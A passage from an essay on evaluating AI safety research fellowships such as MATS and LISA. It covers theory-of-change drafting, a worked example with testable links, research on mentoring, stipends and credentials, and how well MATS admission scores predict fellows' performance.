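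A written theory can still be hard to test. Fox, Brozowski and colleagues published a causal diagram for the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), an office and research centre that hosts training programmes. A reader objected that theories of change tend to show a route to impact but leave out when each step happens and who does it. The reader also objected that the last stages of LISA's plan relied on a single channel with no backup, and recommended critical path planning, which NASA used for the Apollo programme.

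The criticism about dates was only partly fair, because Fox and colleagues had given themselves two years to achieve five aims, though they did not say which steps should come first or when. The objection to the single path is in tension with Anderson's rule that every step must be necessary, since a path that follows the rule has no alternative routes. A theory of change can address this by including two mechanisms for an important link where two exist. If LISA's residents could influence the big AI companies by joining them or by publishing work the companies use, each route should have its own date and test.

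### Common drafting faults

The most common mistake is to restate an activity as an outcome. Fox and colleagues list providing a supportive and productive research environment as one of four "outputs". This is LISA's daily activity, and LISA would achieve it even if no resident's work improved. ERA lists "effectively communicating research" among its short-term outcomes, but mostly describes its own emphasis on presentation skills. Anderson's ban on stating actions as outcomes rules out many of these. Another check is whether the organisers could make the sentence true without a response from anyone else. If they could, it describes an activity or an output.

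Some assumptions are worded so that they can't fail a test. If a research programme assumes that its fellows want to learn, fellows who competed with 600 others for a place will say that they do. The word "some" also makes a claim too easy to satisfy. LISA's aims include alumni moving into key AI safety positions, some of whom would otherwise have had careers elsewhere, and two such people would be enough to meet that aim. Organisers usually disagree about what number should replace "some", and it is better for them to discuss this before the results arrive.

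A causal link without a time limit also can't be shown to fail, because an alumnus who hasn't found a safety job after three years could still find one in the fourth. An approximate date is enough to prevent this, and Mayne recommends including one.

Anderson warns against two mistakes in choosing indicators. One is measuring a cause of the result instead of the result itself, such as counting immunisations to find out whether children are healthy. Counting networking events to measure collaboration is the same mistake. The other is choosing an indicator because the data are already available. She has seen programmes use test scores to measure young people's progress when nothing in the programme was meant to raise those scores. Fellowships nearly always have satisfaction surveys, so they tend to use satisfaction to measure other outcomes too. ERA treated low satisfaction as a failure but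 also warned against chasing better survey scores.

Finally, designers may promise outcomes for which they can't be held accountable. *Six Theory of Change Pitfalls to Avoid*, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, lists "confusing accountability with hope" first. Organisers can reasonably hope that a fellowship will reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, but no observation in the next few years will show whether forty graduates did so. Designers should mark the last link in the chain that the organisers agree to be judged on.

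### A worked example

Imagine a 12-week research fellowship that runs from June to August 2027. It receives 1,200 applications for 40 places and costs $2 million in total, or $50,000 a place. Its organisers set this goal:

> In August 2028, a year after the fellowship ends, the share of fellows working full time in AI safety will be at least 20 percentage points higher than the share among applicants who narrowly missed a place.

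That amounts to eight more people out of forty. The organisers will repeat the comparison in 2030 to find out whether the fellowship converted people or only accelerated them. Working backwards and then turning the chain round gives six links:

| Link | Mechanism and conditions | How much and by when | False if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Admissions find able people who lack an equally good route | Tests pick out research ability and interviews ask about other offers, provided enough able applicants have none | At least 30 of the 40 have no other offer of a safety job or fellowship in May 2027 | More than 10 have one |
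| 2. Fellows get better at choosing and planning research | Mentors criticise each fellow's own work and the fellow revises it, provided mentors give an hour a week | By August 2027, judges who don't know which is which prefer the week-12 proposal to the week-1 proposal for at least 28 fellows | Mentors gave the time and the judges prefer it for fewer than 28 |
| 3. Fellows can prove their ability | A deadline gets projects finished and mentors see enough to write a detailed reference, provided projects fit into 12 weeks | At least 30 have a finished piece of work and a willing referee by October 2027 | Projects were small enough and fewer than 30 have both |
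| 4. Employers interview fellows because of that proof | Hiring managers read the work or call the mentor, provided they are hiring juniors | At least 24 have had an interview by February 2028, and employers cite the work or reference for half of them | Employers were hiring and either figure falls short |
| 5. More fellows enter safety work than otherwise would | Interviews lead to offers they would not have had, provided fellows still want the work | A gap of 20 percentage points over near-miss applicants in August 2028 | The gap is close to zero |
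| 6. The field gets more or better safety work | Fellows fill posts that would have stayed empty or gone to weaker candidates, provided such posts exist | Employers say so of at least half the fellows they hired, by August 2029 | For most of these hires, employers had an equally good candidate |

The threshold in link 2 is 28 fellows because judges who were guessing would prefer the later proposal for about 20, and would reach 28 only about once in a hundred tries. Even a real improvement might not be due to the mentors, because people also get better at writing proposals with practice.

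A published figure helps to keep the target for link 5 realistic. MATS found that 61 per cent of scholars in its spring 2024 extension were working full time on AI safety within five months. If about 60 per cent of these fellows do the same, a 20-point gap means that 40 per cent of the near-miss applicants also find safety work. A 50-point gap would mean that only 10 per cent did, which is hard to believe of people who missed admission by a mark or two.

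The organisers' own choices can cause the chain to lose people early. The highest-scoring applicants often have other offers, so a committee that admits strictly by score may break link 1 while believing it has done its job well. The table also omits what mentors gain, as ERA does. A side link could state that at least three-quarters of the mentors will agree to return in 2028 because research managers handle scheduling and routine problems for them. If mentors leave, link 2 will fail the next year, however good the applicants are.

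Links 1 to 4 produce results between May 2027 and February 2028, before anyone can measure the goal. If judges see no improvement in the proposals, the organisers can change the mentoring before the next cohort arrives. Link 5 is slower and noisier. With 40 fellows and 40 near-miss applicants, chance alone could produce a gap of about 20 points or hide a real one, so the organisers should plan to pool several cohorts and keep the admission scores and contact details of the people they turn away.

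## How training changes what participants can do and who will hire them

The invented fellowship expects mentors to improve fellows' research, and it expects finished papers and references to get fellows interviews. A real fellow might instead get a job because she learned to train language models, met her future employer at a dinner, or could afford to spend three months on research for the first time. These all happen during the same period, so it is hard to tell afterwards which of them helped. Knowing which helped matters because some parts of a programme cost much more than others. If fellows benefit mainly from paid time, an organiser could give grants without providing an office, seminars or mentors.

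The direct way to test a mechanism is to withhold the feature it depends on from some randomly chosen participants and see whether the expected result disappears.

| Mechanism | What it predicts | What to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | Participants can do tasks that defeated them at the start, and beginners gain most | The taught exercises, keeping the projects |
| Research judgement learned from a mentor | Fellows plan better projects, even on topics the mentor never discussed | Some of the mentor's meetings, with other staff filling the time |
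| A finished piece of work | Fellows who finish get more interviews than equally able fellows whose projects overran | The extra months in which many fellows finish |
| A credential or reference | Employers prefer an application that names the programme or mentor to an identical one that doesn't | The name or the reference, from copies of the application |
| Professional contacts | Offers and joint projects come through people fellows met on the programme | Networking events or the shared office |
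| Paid time | People without savings gain most, and a grant alone does nearly as much good | Everything except the stipend |
| Testing one's fit | Some participants change their plans, in both directions, and rarely change back | The hands-on project, keeping the careers talks |
| Motivation from peers | People work harder and stay in the field longer when they have company | The cohort, by having some people take part alone |

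Few organisers would withhold mentors from fellows who joined for the mentoring. They can instead offer a random half of the cohort something extra, such as a second mentor, and learn nearly as much as they would by withholding mentors. Most of the evidence that distinguishes between mechanisms comes from other sciences.

### Skill and judgement

Bootcamps such as ARENA teach by having people write code, get stuck and fix it with an instructor nearby. The closest large study of intensive short courses, *Null Effects of Boot Camps and Short-Format Training for PHD Students* (Feldon, Jeong and colleagues, 2017), followed 294 students in the life sciences at 53 American institutions, some of whom had attended a boot camp or summer course lasting up to several weeks. Across 115 measures of skill, socialisation and publishing, it found no statistically significant difference between those who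 had attended and those who had not.

*When Do Workshops Work?* (Word, 2017) was a reply from the Carpentries, which run two-day coding workshops for researchers and so had a stake in the answer. Word pointed out that only 48 of the 294 students had taken a short course. The courses also had different aims, so averaging a good writing course with statistics courses could hide its effect, and the students' later PhD training might have taught the same material.

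With only 48 people in one group and 246 in the other, a study can reliably detect differences of about 0.44 standard deviations or more. A gain of 0.44 would move an average student to about the 67th percentile, and the study would probably miss a gain half that size. The result therefore counts against claims of large and lasting effects, but it doesn't show that bootcamps teach nothing.

It also casts doubt on the evidence bootcamps usually offer. In *Biosciences Proposal Bootcamp*, 96 per cent of respondents said the course had improved their research proposal a moderate amount or a great deal. Word reports that 77 per cent of respondents to a Carpentries survey felt more confident with the tools they had learned, and argues that people can judge their own confidence and working habits. That is fair, but a confident programmer may still write bad code. An AI safety bootcamp should test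 participants on tasks within a few weeks of the course ending, before those who go on to SPAR or MATS learn the same things there.

Research judgement is harder to teach in a class. A mentor might tell a fellow that her experiment would give the same result whether or not her hypothesis was true. After hearing such objections for ten weeks, she may start to raise them herself. The mentor's effect is hard to measure because good mentors attract good students.

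*Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) avoids much of that problem. Using records of 37,157 mentors and students, it matched scientists who would later win a prize with others who had equivalent records up to that point on eleven measures, including citations, number of students and university rank, so a student choosing a supervisor would have had trouble telling them apart. The two groups of students got first jobs at similarly ranked universities. For about ten years the future prizewinners' students did worse, averaging 28 citations a year against 37 for the others. Then they overtook the others, and they were eventually about twice as likely to win a prize themselves.

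The mentors had equally good reputations when their students entered the job market, so the later gap seems to reflect what the students had learned. But the ablest students may have sensed which supervisor was better, or mentors who became famous may have helped their former students win prizes. The second explanation is somewhat less likely, because the gap was just as large for students who had graduated at least ten years before their mentor's prize.

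Anyone who evaluated these mentors after five years would have recommended the wrong ones. But an advantage that takes a decade to appear may be of little use to a programme that expects the important decisions about AI to be made within a few years. Ma and colleagues also found that students did better when they worked on different topics from their mentors and wrote a smaller share of their papers with them. The more independent students may have been more able to begin with, but the finding is still a reason to let fellows choose their own projects where possible.

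The Nazi expulsion of professors provides stronger evidence that mentors matter. The Nazis removed about 18 per cent of Germany's mathematics professors in 1933 and 1934, including some of the most eminent (Times Higher Education, *A lesson from history*, 2010). Their students lost them for reasons unrelated to the students' ability. Waldinger (2010), in *Quality matters*, used the expulsions to estimate that raising the quality of a department's professors by one standard deviation made its PhD students 13 percentage points more likely to publish their dissertation in a top journal. But students who lost a professor lost the teaching, the reference and the introductions together, so the study can't show which of them mattered.

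Average mentoring seems to do much less. *Promoting professional identity, motivation, and persistence* cites a meta-analysis of 166 studies that found a correlation of 0.19 between having a mentor and academic success, which accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation between students. Timing may matter too. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) analysed 18,856 researchers, mostly in neuroscience and related fields, and found that postdoctoral mentors contributed more to their success than graduate mentors. If the same holds in AI safety, senior mentors, who are scarce, may help people with research experience more than beginners.

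The teaching need not come from the senior mentor. Feldon, Litson and colleagues recruited 336 biology PhD students for *Postdocs’ Lab Engagement Predicts Trajectories of Ph.D. Students’ Skill Development* and scored their writing every year for four years. The supervisor's mentoring did not predict which students improved. Students whose labs had postdoctoral researchers taking an active part in discussions had 4.2 times the odds of improving steadily. For a student who otherwise had a 25 per cent chance, that would mean a 58 per cent chance, a little more than double. The true odds ratio could be anywhere from 1.6 to 11, and labs where postdocs speak up may be better run in other ways.

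The typical MATS scholar in winter 2023–24 had about two hours a week of a mentor's time, so research managers and more experienced scholars may have done much of the teaching. MATS could test this by randomly choosing half its research groups and sending alumni to their weekly discussions.

### Finished work, references and contacts

A finished paper lets an employer judge a fellow's ability without relying on anyone's opinion. Ten weeks is often too short to write one. Scholars who stayed for MATS's four-month extension in 2024 generally said they had only begun to build momentum during the main programme. About three-quarters of them went on to publish a paper, a blog post or code. MATS had chosen them partly for their mentors' endorsements and their research plans, so comparing them with scholars who left after ten weeks would overstate the effect of the extra months.

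More publications do not always lead to a better next step. *How Does the Duration of an Undergraduate Research Training Program Impact…* compared two-year and one-year versions of a programme. Students on the longer version had more publications and higher ratings for research skills, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how many went on to graduate school. If publications got students into graduate school, more students from the longer version should have gone. AI safety employers may care more about papers than graduate schools do. A fellowship can find out by asking employers which part of each application led to the interview.

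A mentor who has watched a fellow for ten weeks knows whether the fellow notices their own mistakes and what they do when an experiment fails, which a CV doesn't show. References depend on trust, so an employer who knows the mentor should give the reference more weight than one who doesn't. Employers can also infer from the programme's name that the fellow got through competitive admissions.

It is easier to count the contacts participants make than to judge how useful they are. By the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, the median MATS scholar knew five more professionals they would feel comfortable asking for advice, and five more potential collaborators. Scholars who took part remotely gained fewer, which is consistent with meeting in person making a difference, but only five of the 63 were remote throughout.

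Experienced researchers may need different contacts from beginners. *Peer Effects in Science*, which also uses the Nazi dismissals, found that the quality of the local department mattered a great deal to PhD students but made no difference to professors' productivity. Professors did benefit from good co-authors, wherever those co-authors worked. A physics professor moving into AI safety might get more from one introduction to the right collaborator than from three months in a shared office.

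### Paid time, fit and peers

A stipend can let someone do three months of full-time research that they would otherwise have to fit around a job. When MATS asked alumni what stipend they would have accepted, though, 35 per cent said they would have come for nothing, and the average answer was $2,160 a month. MATS cut the stipend from $40 an hour to $30, or $4,800 a month, which freed enough money for about 18 more scholars. The alumni surveyed already knew how much they had gained from the programme, and some had savings. The survey also missed the people for whom money mattered most, because those who couldn't live on the stipend had never joined the programme.

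Research on postdoctoral fellowships from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gives some idea of the combined effect of money and a prestigious award. *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) used all applications from 1980 to 2000, and one of its methods compared applicants on either side of the funding threshold. Winning a fellowship led to about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 20 per cent.

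*Postdoctoral Fellowships and Career Choice in Science* (NBER Digest, 2018) describes a later study of 14,276 people who applied for the same kind of fellowship between 1996 and 2008. The study compared winners with very similar applicants who were unsuccessful. Winning raised the chance of later receiving NIH research funding by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points, and the chance of receiving an R01, the grant that usually marks an independent research career, by 4.6 to 6.1 points.

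The extra publication is hard to explain by prestige alone, since someone had to do the research. The later grants are more ambiguous because the earlier award may have impressed reviewers. Neither study can separate the effect of the money from that of the title, because every winner got both. A funder could separate them by giving some applicants only the money and others only the title.

Paid time also lets people find out whether they like research. In winter 2023–24 Neel Nanda gave 30 people about a month of remote training in interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. They finished with a research project in pairs, and he then chose ten of them for the main programme. Jay Bailey, who was not chosen in an earlier round, said the training had helped him decide whether to pursue interpretability long term. This kind of trial costs far less than a full fellowship. A good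 way to evaluate it is to record everyone's plans before and after the month, including those of people who withdraw, and check a year later whether they kept to them.

Peers can help by making an unusual career feel normal, or by offering support on a bad day. In the same MATS cohort, 38 per cent of scholars said their mentor was the most valuable part of the programme, and half of the rest named their fellow scholars. These answers don't show that peers made anyone work harder, because people also learn from peers and later get jobs through them. Organisers would need to ask scholars what being around their peers changed.

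### How the mechanisms combine

Adam Kaufman's account in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* includes several mechanisms. At Harvard he joined a student reading group on AI safety, where he made most of his close friends. He thinks he probably needed to be around people planning safety careers to consider one seriously. At one of the group's retreats he talked to Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, and he believes this conversation probably led to his present job. He then applied to MATS, did the programme at Redwood, took time off university and stayed. He says he could not have taken the job without first interning there, through MATS or some other route.

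If the friends, the conversation and the internship were all necessary, removing any one of them would have prevented him from getting the job. A removal test therefore shows only what a feature adds when the others are in place. Organisers who copied the internship but not the student group might get much less benefit than they expected from the test.

Marius Hobbhahn already had a grant before MATS, so his story is partly a removal test. He found the money encouraging as well as useful, since it meant someone had bet on him. At MATS he had time to work out a research agenda and run experiments, met people who became founding members of Apollo, and had a mentor, Evan Hubinger, who supported the idea. MATS's contribution was therefore more likely the time, people and encouragement than money.

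### What MATS participants report

MATS asked its winter 2023–24 scholars at the start and end of the programme what obstacles they faced to a career in AI safety research. Most obstacles became less common. Those that declined most were lack of mentorship, lack of collaborators, inexperience with a particular research agenda, and difficulty writing grant proposals. This fits what the programme offered, since it had provided mentors, introductions and workshops on grant applications. More than 60 per cent of scholars still named their publication record as an obstacle at the end.

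Funding was the exception and became a more common obstacle. At the start, 69 per cent of scholars lacked confidence in submitting a grant proposal, and by the end 82 per cent felt confident. But learning to apply for grants did not increase the funding available. MATS suggested that funding had seemed less of a problem at the start because everyone had just received a stipend. The availability of AI safety funding may have changed since then, but the survey shows how a programme can train people successfully and still leave them unable to do the work for lack of funding.

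On a ten-point scale, scholars rated their own technical skill 1.5 points higher at the end and their research judgement 1.4 points higher. Some scholars' ratings fell, possibly because they had discovered how much they didn't know. Mentors rated scholars only once, halfway through, so their scores can't show whether anyone improved.

In the third quarter of 2025, MATS asked alumni which mechanisms explained the programme's effect on them. It received 123 responses, and an unsigned page analysing the results covers 106 of them:

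| Mechanism | Times named |
|---|---|
| Research or technical skill | 32 |
| Stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| Reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

The page concludes that connections and résumés dominate the list, but skill is the largest single item, with 32 mentions, or 45 if staff support counts as training. Résumés, connections and references come out ahead only when grouped, with 75 mentions together. The mentions add up to 126, so some people must have given more than one answer, and the 75 mentions may come from far fewer than 75 people. The grouping is also debatable, since a résumé may be stronger because it carries the MATS name or because it lists a good paper, which takes skill to write.

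Alumni chose whether to answer the survey, and MATS warns that those who did were disproportionately engaged and successful. People whose references had led nowhere were probably less likely to answer. Even successful alumni rarely know why an employer picked them. The published list also has no separate entry for paid time, peers or testing one's fit, so it can't show how much those mattered. The survey is reasonable evidence that many alumni valued both skills and credentials, but not that either mattered more.

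### Telling skill from a credential

The invented fellowship plans to test skill by having judges compare early and late proposals blind. The study of biology students shows how to make this test stricter. Each student submitted a piece they had written alone within the previous four months. Without knowing who wrote each piece, two raters scored it on twelve skills, such as stating a testable hypothesis, choosing proper controls and admitting a study's limitations. Their scores agreed closely. About half the students stayed level or declined slightly over four years of full-time training, so a fellowship should not assume that ten weeks will visibly improve skill.

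A fellowship could ask its fellows to plan a study of an unfamiliar problem in the first week and a study of another in the last. Half the fellows would get the problems in the opposite order, in case one is easier. Applicants who narrowly missed a place should do the same exercise, as a comparison group. Both groups would need the same rules about using AI systems, which can now produce a respectable research plan in minutes.

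To measure the credential's effect, organisers could ask employers to judge real applications, with the applicants' permission. In some copies, the organisers would replace the programme's name with a neutral phrase such as "three-month research project", so that the applicant didn't appear to have been idle. Each hiring manager would see a mixture of the two versions, but never the same applicant twice, and would say whom they would interview.

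Suppose managers would interview 50 per cent of applicants with the name and 35 per cent without it. Reliably detecting that gap would take about 170 judgements of each version, or roughly 40 managers reading nine applications each. A third version without the mentor's reference would show what the reference adds, but would need more readers. In a field this small, some managers will recognise a paper or its authors, so organisers should ask afterwards whether they did and check whether the result changes when those judgements are excluded.

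Even if the gap is large, employers may be acting sensibly, because the programme's name may be good evidence of an applicant's ability. But if the name helps applicants get interviews and blind judges see no improvement in their work, the programme is mainly screening candidates, and a shorter, cheaper one might do that just as well.

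## Selecting participants: what admission scores predict

A fellowship that mainly screens candidates is worth its cost only if the organisers can tell who will do good research. Selection matters to other fellowships too, because mentors have little time and fellows who are ready to use their advice benefit more from it. But selecting for readiness also increases the selection effect, which makes a programme's results harder to interpret.

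The benefit and the selection effect both grow with r, the correlation between admission scores and later performance, which is 0 if the scores predict nothing and 1 if they predict perfectly. Suppose the organisers admit the top scorers and teach them nothing. The fellows will still outperform the average applicant by about

r × i

standard deviations, where i is how many standard deviations the fellows' average score lies above the average applicant's. If scores follow a bell curve, i is about 2 at MATS's acceptance rate of 5.7 per cent. With r at 0.3, the average fellow would do better than 73 per cent of applicants before any training, and with r at 0.5, better than 84 per cent. More accurate admissions therefore help mentors and employers, but make a high placement rate weaker evidence that the training works.

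### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

The most detailed public evidence on selection comes from MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis of 31 short reports dated May 2026. Its summaries sometimes conflict with its tables, and the tables are more reliable.

About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, the first cohort for which it reviewed applications centrally. Previously, each stream (a mentor or group of mentors) had reviewed its own. At stage one, applicants described their background and chose research tracks, and a language model screened out clearly unsuitable applicants. At stage two, a language model graded the rest. On the empirical track, the composite score was 50 per cent research skills, 35 per cent technical execution and 15 per cent soft skills. The top 600 or so went on to stage three, along with some applicants whom MATS let through separately. Everyone at stage three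 applied to particular streams, whose mentors ranked them. MATS made about 120 offers and put 63 more people on a waiting list.

The analysis measures prediction mostly by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen successful applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, the composite had an AUC of 0.82 for predicting which of 1,683 empirical-track applicants the mentors would rank. That figure overstates how well the composite predicts mentors' choices, because mentors never saw most of the low scorers. Among the 791 applicants who reached stage three, the AUC was 0.68.

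Part of the difficulty is that mentors want different skills, and a single score has to compromise between them. Mentors in interpretability streams gave most weight to mathematics and research skills, while those working on the control and oversight of AI systems valued software engineering and soft skills.

MATS recommends rejecting everyone below about the 30th or 40th percentile of stage-three applicants, arguing that nobody there has a real chance. The table in MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* contradicts this. Mentors ranked 19 per cent of the applicants who scored in the lowest tenth, 30 per cent of those in the third-lowest tenth and under 2 per cent of those in the fourth-lowest. A floor at the 40th percentile would have removed 33 of the 130 applicants whom mentors ranked. MATS may have advanced some of those 33 as exceptions, for good reasons,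 but a floor would need to allow for such exceptions.

### The coding test

In earlier cohorts, MATS used a standard coding test from the company CodeSignal. According to MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, the test predicted admission in three successive cohorts, with AUCs of 0.71, 0.70 and 0.78. Its correlations with mentors' later ratings of the fellows were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. Each cohort had only 57 to 71 fellows with both a test score and a rating, but pooling the cohorts gives a correlation of about −0.09, with a margin of error of roughly 0.15. A strong positive correlation among fellows is therefore very unlikely. MATS calls the mismatch between the admission and rating results a paradox, and recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

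Admission scores may predict performance among applicants even if they correlate weakly with fellows' ratings, because only people who got in are rated. A score usually predicts less well among them than among everyone who applied. One reason is range restriction, which *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines as a narrower spread of scores in the group studied than in the applicant pool. If a programme admitted the top 5.7 per cent on a score that correlated 0.5 with performance across all applicants, the correlation among its fellows would be about 0.2. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* quotes the psychologist Cyril Burt, who more than half a century ago called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an examination by how well it ranks the people it selected.

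Admission scores can also fail to predict performance among admitted fellows even when those scores vary widely. Huber, Cohen and Staub (2022), in *A ’compensatory selection’ effect with standardized tests*, found no significant correlation between height and overall contribution among 540 professional basketball players in the 2018 season, whose heights ranged from 5 feet 9 to 7 feet 3. Height helps in basketball, but a short player reaches the professional league only by being exceptional in other ways, while a very tall one may get there mostly on height. Similarly, a fellow with a poor coding score probably got into MATS because another part of the application was very good.

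Huber and colleagues simulated college admissions and found that when staff relied on a useless test, its scores correlated negatively with success among those admitted, because the test had let in people with nothing else to recommend them. They conclude that finding no correlation is evidence in favour of a test. The pooled MATS figure is ambiguous by this reasoning, since it is close to zero, which favours the test, but also slightly negative. The interpretation also depends on how much weight reviewers gave the coding test, which MATS used at stage two in those cohorts.

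The individual rating scales give weak evidence that this kind of compensation took place. Coding scores correlated negatively with mentors' ratings of "mission alignment", or commitment to AI safety, in all three cohorts (−0.29, −0.33 and −0.14). A negative correlation would arise among fellows if reviewers accepted weak coders who were strongly committed and strong coders who were less so. Learning to code is unlikely to make people care less about AI safety.

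MATS could check whether selection makes coding ability and motivation negatively correlated among its fellows, because it also has scores for the applicants it rejected. If the two are unrelated among all applicants but negatively correlated among fellows, selection is the cause. *Predictive validity of admission tests and educational attainment on preclinical academic performance* (Jaehn, Hissbach and colleagues, 2025) makes the same kind of comparison for German medical schools. Better school grades went with better scores on the main admission test, with a correlation of 0.28 among everyone who took the test but only 0.10 among those who enrolled.

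Statistical corrections are of limited help. In the German study, correcting for range restriction raised the test's correlation with university grades from 0.18 to 0.23. Sackett and colleagues found that researchers who study hiring had overcorrected for decades, and they advise against correcting without good information about how narrow the range is. Huber and colleagues know of no correction for compensation. MATS may still be right to drop the coding test, since in summer 2026 a newer version added almost nothing to the composite in predicting whom mentors ranked, according to MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* A better trial would give applicants the test, hide their scores from everyone who chooses fellows, and later compare the scores with mentors' ratings.

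### How much an application can predict

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combined the coding score with education, measures of experience and, in the two later cohorts, reviewers' scores. Together these explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variance in mentors' ratings of fellows in the three cohorts. The overview gives the figure as "at most ~25%", but two of the three figures are higher.

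The overview may be more accurate, though for a reason it doesn't give. A statistical model with many predictors and few people will always appear to explain some of the variation by chance. The report lists five predictors for the first cohort and nine for the others, with 55 to 67 fellows in each. Random numbers would on average have appeared to explain 9, 14 and 17 per cent of the variation in the three cohorts. The standard adjustment for this reduces MATS's figures to about 0, 23 and 12 per cent.

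That result is fairly ordinary. Sackett and colleagues estimate that structured interviews, the best single method on their list, correlate 0.42 with job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured interviews and 0.07 for years of experience. Combinations of five common methods had an average correlation of 0.47, which accounts for 22 per cent of the variance in performance.

Human reviewers seem to have assessed applications better than the simplest automated method. In MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, scores from a central human review explained 16 and 18 per cent of the variance in two cohorts. Counts of skills that a language model had labelled "familiar", "applied" or "expert" explained 5 and 6 per cent, little more than chance would. The full automated system used in 2026 is more elaborate, but MATS did not yet have mentor ratings to test it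 against.

MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* found that applications also predicted whether alumni later published, with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78. These AUCs are probably optimistic too, because MATS tested the models on the same small groups it used to build them. In the two latest cohorts, the strongest predictor was the reviewers' score for earlier publications. A fellowship's count of alumni papers therefore partly reflects publishing skills that participants had before they joined.

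#### What the mentors' ratings measure

Some of the unexplained variance comes from the ratings themselves. Mentors scored fellows on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single factor accounted for 60 to 69 per cent of the variation across the four scales, compared with about 25 per cent expected if the scales were unrelated. MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor who likes a fellow's work rates them higher on every scale. Another possible explanation is that good fellows are good at several things. Having a second person rate the same work without seeing the first person's scores would help distinguish between these explanations.

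Mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts. MATS takes this as a sign that the applicant pool limits quality more than the selection method does. But mentors may rate fellows against what they have come to expect, so the average could stay the same even if fellows improved.

### Changing judgements of 60 junior researchers

Experienced researchers also misjudge people they meet in person. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (LawrenceC, 2023) includes a small exercise by an anonymous senior researcher, who listed 60 junior people they had met before 2021, all already motivated by AI safety. The researcher guessed how promising each had seemed at the time, then rated how promising each seemed now, often after looking up what the person had done since.

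Ratings on the ten-point scale changed by an average of 0.05 points, with a standard deviation of 1.37. The researcher's first ratings were therefore about right on average but often wrong about individuals. A standard deviation of 1.37 is large when most of the ratings lay between 5 and 8. The two people who now seemed most promising had first struck the researcher as "somewhat above average" and "below average". Underrating such people is a serious failure if a few participants account for most of a programme's value.

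The researcher warned against taking the numbers too seriously, because they had reconstructed the first impressions from memory. Knowing how someone turned out tends to shift the remembered impression towards the outcome, so the original judgements were probably less accurate than these figures suggest. But some of the changes reflect people really becoming more or less promising, not just errors in judgement. A single meeting also gives less information than a full application. The exercise supports MATS's finding that selection is uncertain, but it can't be used to estimate how uncertain a particular admission score is.

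LawrenceC also collected cases of people who did well after poor assessments. Beth Barnes, who later ran the evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center, attended the machine-learning bootcamp MLAB but thought she had probably scored below its usual threshold on the coding test. When she hired people herself, she found that their performance, even in long work trials, depended on whether they worked in the office and how much attention she gave them. If the same is true of fellowships, a mentor's rating partly reflects the mentor's own supervision, which an application form cannot predict.

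Uncertain selection can also do harm outside the programme. LawrenceC had spoken to several people who gave up on AI safety after MATS or a similar programme rejected them. Yet in summer 2026, mentors ranked 15.2 per cent of returning applicants, compared with 6.2 per cent of first-time ones, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* Returning applicants may have improved or learned how to apply, or the people who came closest the first time may have been the most likely to reapply. Programmes could tell near-miss applicants how close they came in the rejection letter, at almost no expense. Uncertain selection also helps evaluators, because applicants just above and just below the threshold should be much alike.

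### What employers get from the screening

In *MATS alumni impact analysis*, 38 per cent of alumni who described their progress through hiring rounds said MATS had given them "legible career capital", meaning credentials an employer can readily recognise. Applications explain perhaps a fifth of the variance in mentors' ratings, so mentors may learn a good deal during the programme that nobody knew at admission. If applications predicted the ratings almost perfectly, employers could hire from application scores without needing a ten-week fellowship to identify good researchers. An employer who sees only the programme's name on a CV misses most of what mentors may have learned. *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* lists six proposals that MATS Research drew from its interviews, including standardising mentors' evaluations.

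A standard form would make it easier to compare fellows from different programmes. But four scales that mostly record one impression give an employer little more than a single mark, so mentors should record specific observations, such as whether the fellow noticed a flaw in their own experiment. Mentors may also write more kindly when they know an employer will read the form. To test whether the evaluations are useful, organisers could collect sealed ratings from mentors and compare them a year later with ratings from the fellows' job supervisors. If the two were unrelated, the case for screening would depend on admissions alone.

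### Mentors as the programme's clients

Kidd says that mentors decide which fellows MATS takes, and that its main clients are the mentors rather than the fellows. MATS does not pay mentors, and he thinks the best ones will only work with the strongest applicants. He thinks giving such a mentor a slightly weaker fellow could waste the mentor's time, which the field can't easily replace.

MATS also has to choose mentors. For winter 2024–25, 87 researchers offered to mentor and asked for about 223 fellows, but MATS expected to take only 80. Twelve advisers rated the researchers. Enough people were willing to supervise, so the shortage was of highly rated mentors and funded places. It would be worth checking whether the advisers' ratings predict how fellows do, since a badly chosen mentor affects everyone in that mentor's stream.

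A theory of change written only about fellows leaves out much of this. In the invented fellowship, the first link requires most fellows to have no other offer. A mentor who wants help with an experiment has no reason to care about that, and may well prefer an applicant with three other offers. If mentors make the final choice, the organisers can keep to their target only by limiting which applicants mentors can choose from, or by persuading mentors to treat a lack of other offers as a tie-breaker. Otherwise, the fellowship will probably make less difference to each fellow.

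The theory of change should also include the programme's effect on mentors' own research. A fellow can help the field by saving a senior researcher two months of work, even if the fellow then leaves it, or slow its research by taking up two hours of a mentor's time a week and finishing nothing, even if a safety organisation later hires them. The organisers could predict that, within a year, at least half the mentors will have published or built on a fellow's work that they would not otherwise have had time to do. They should ask mentors to name the paper or project, because mentors who chose their own fellows have a reason to remember the choice as a good one.

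## From graduates to jobs and research: vacancies, displacement and capabilities work

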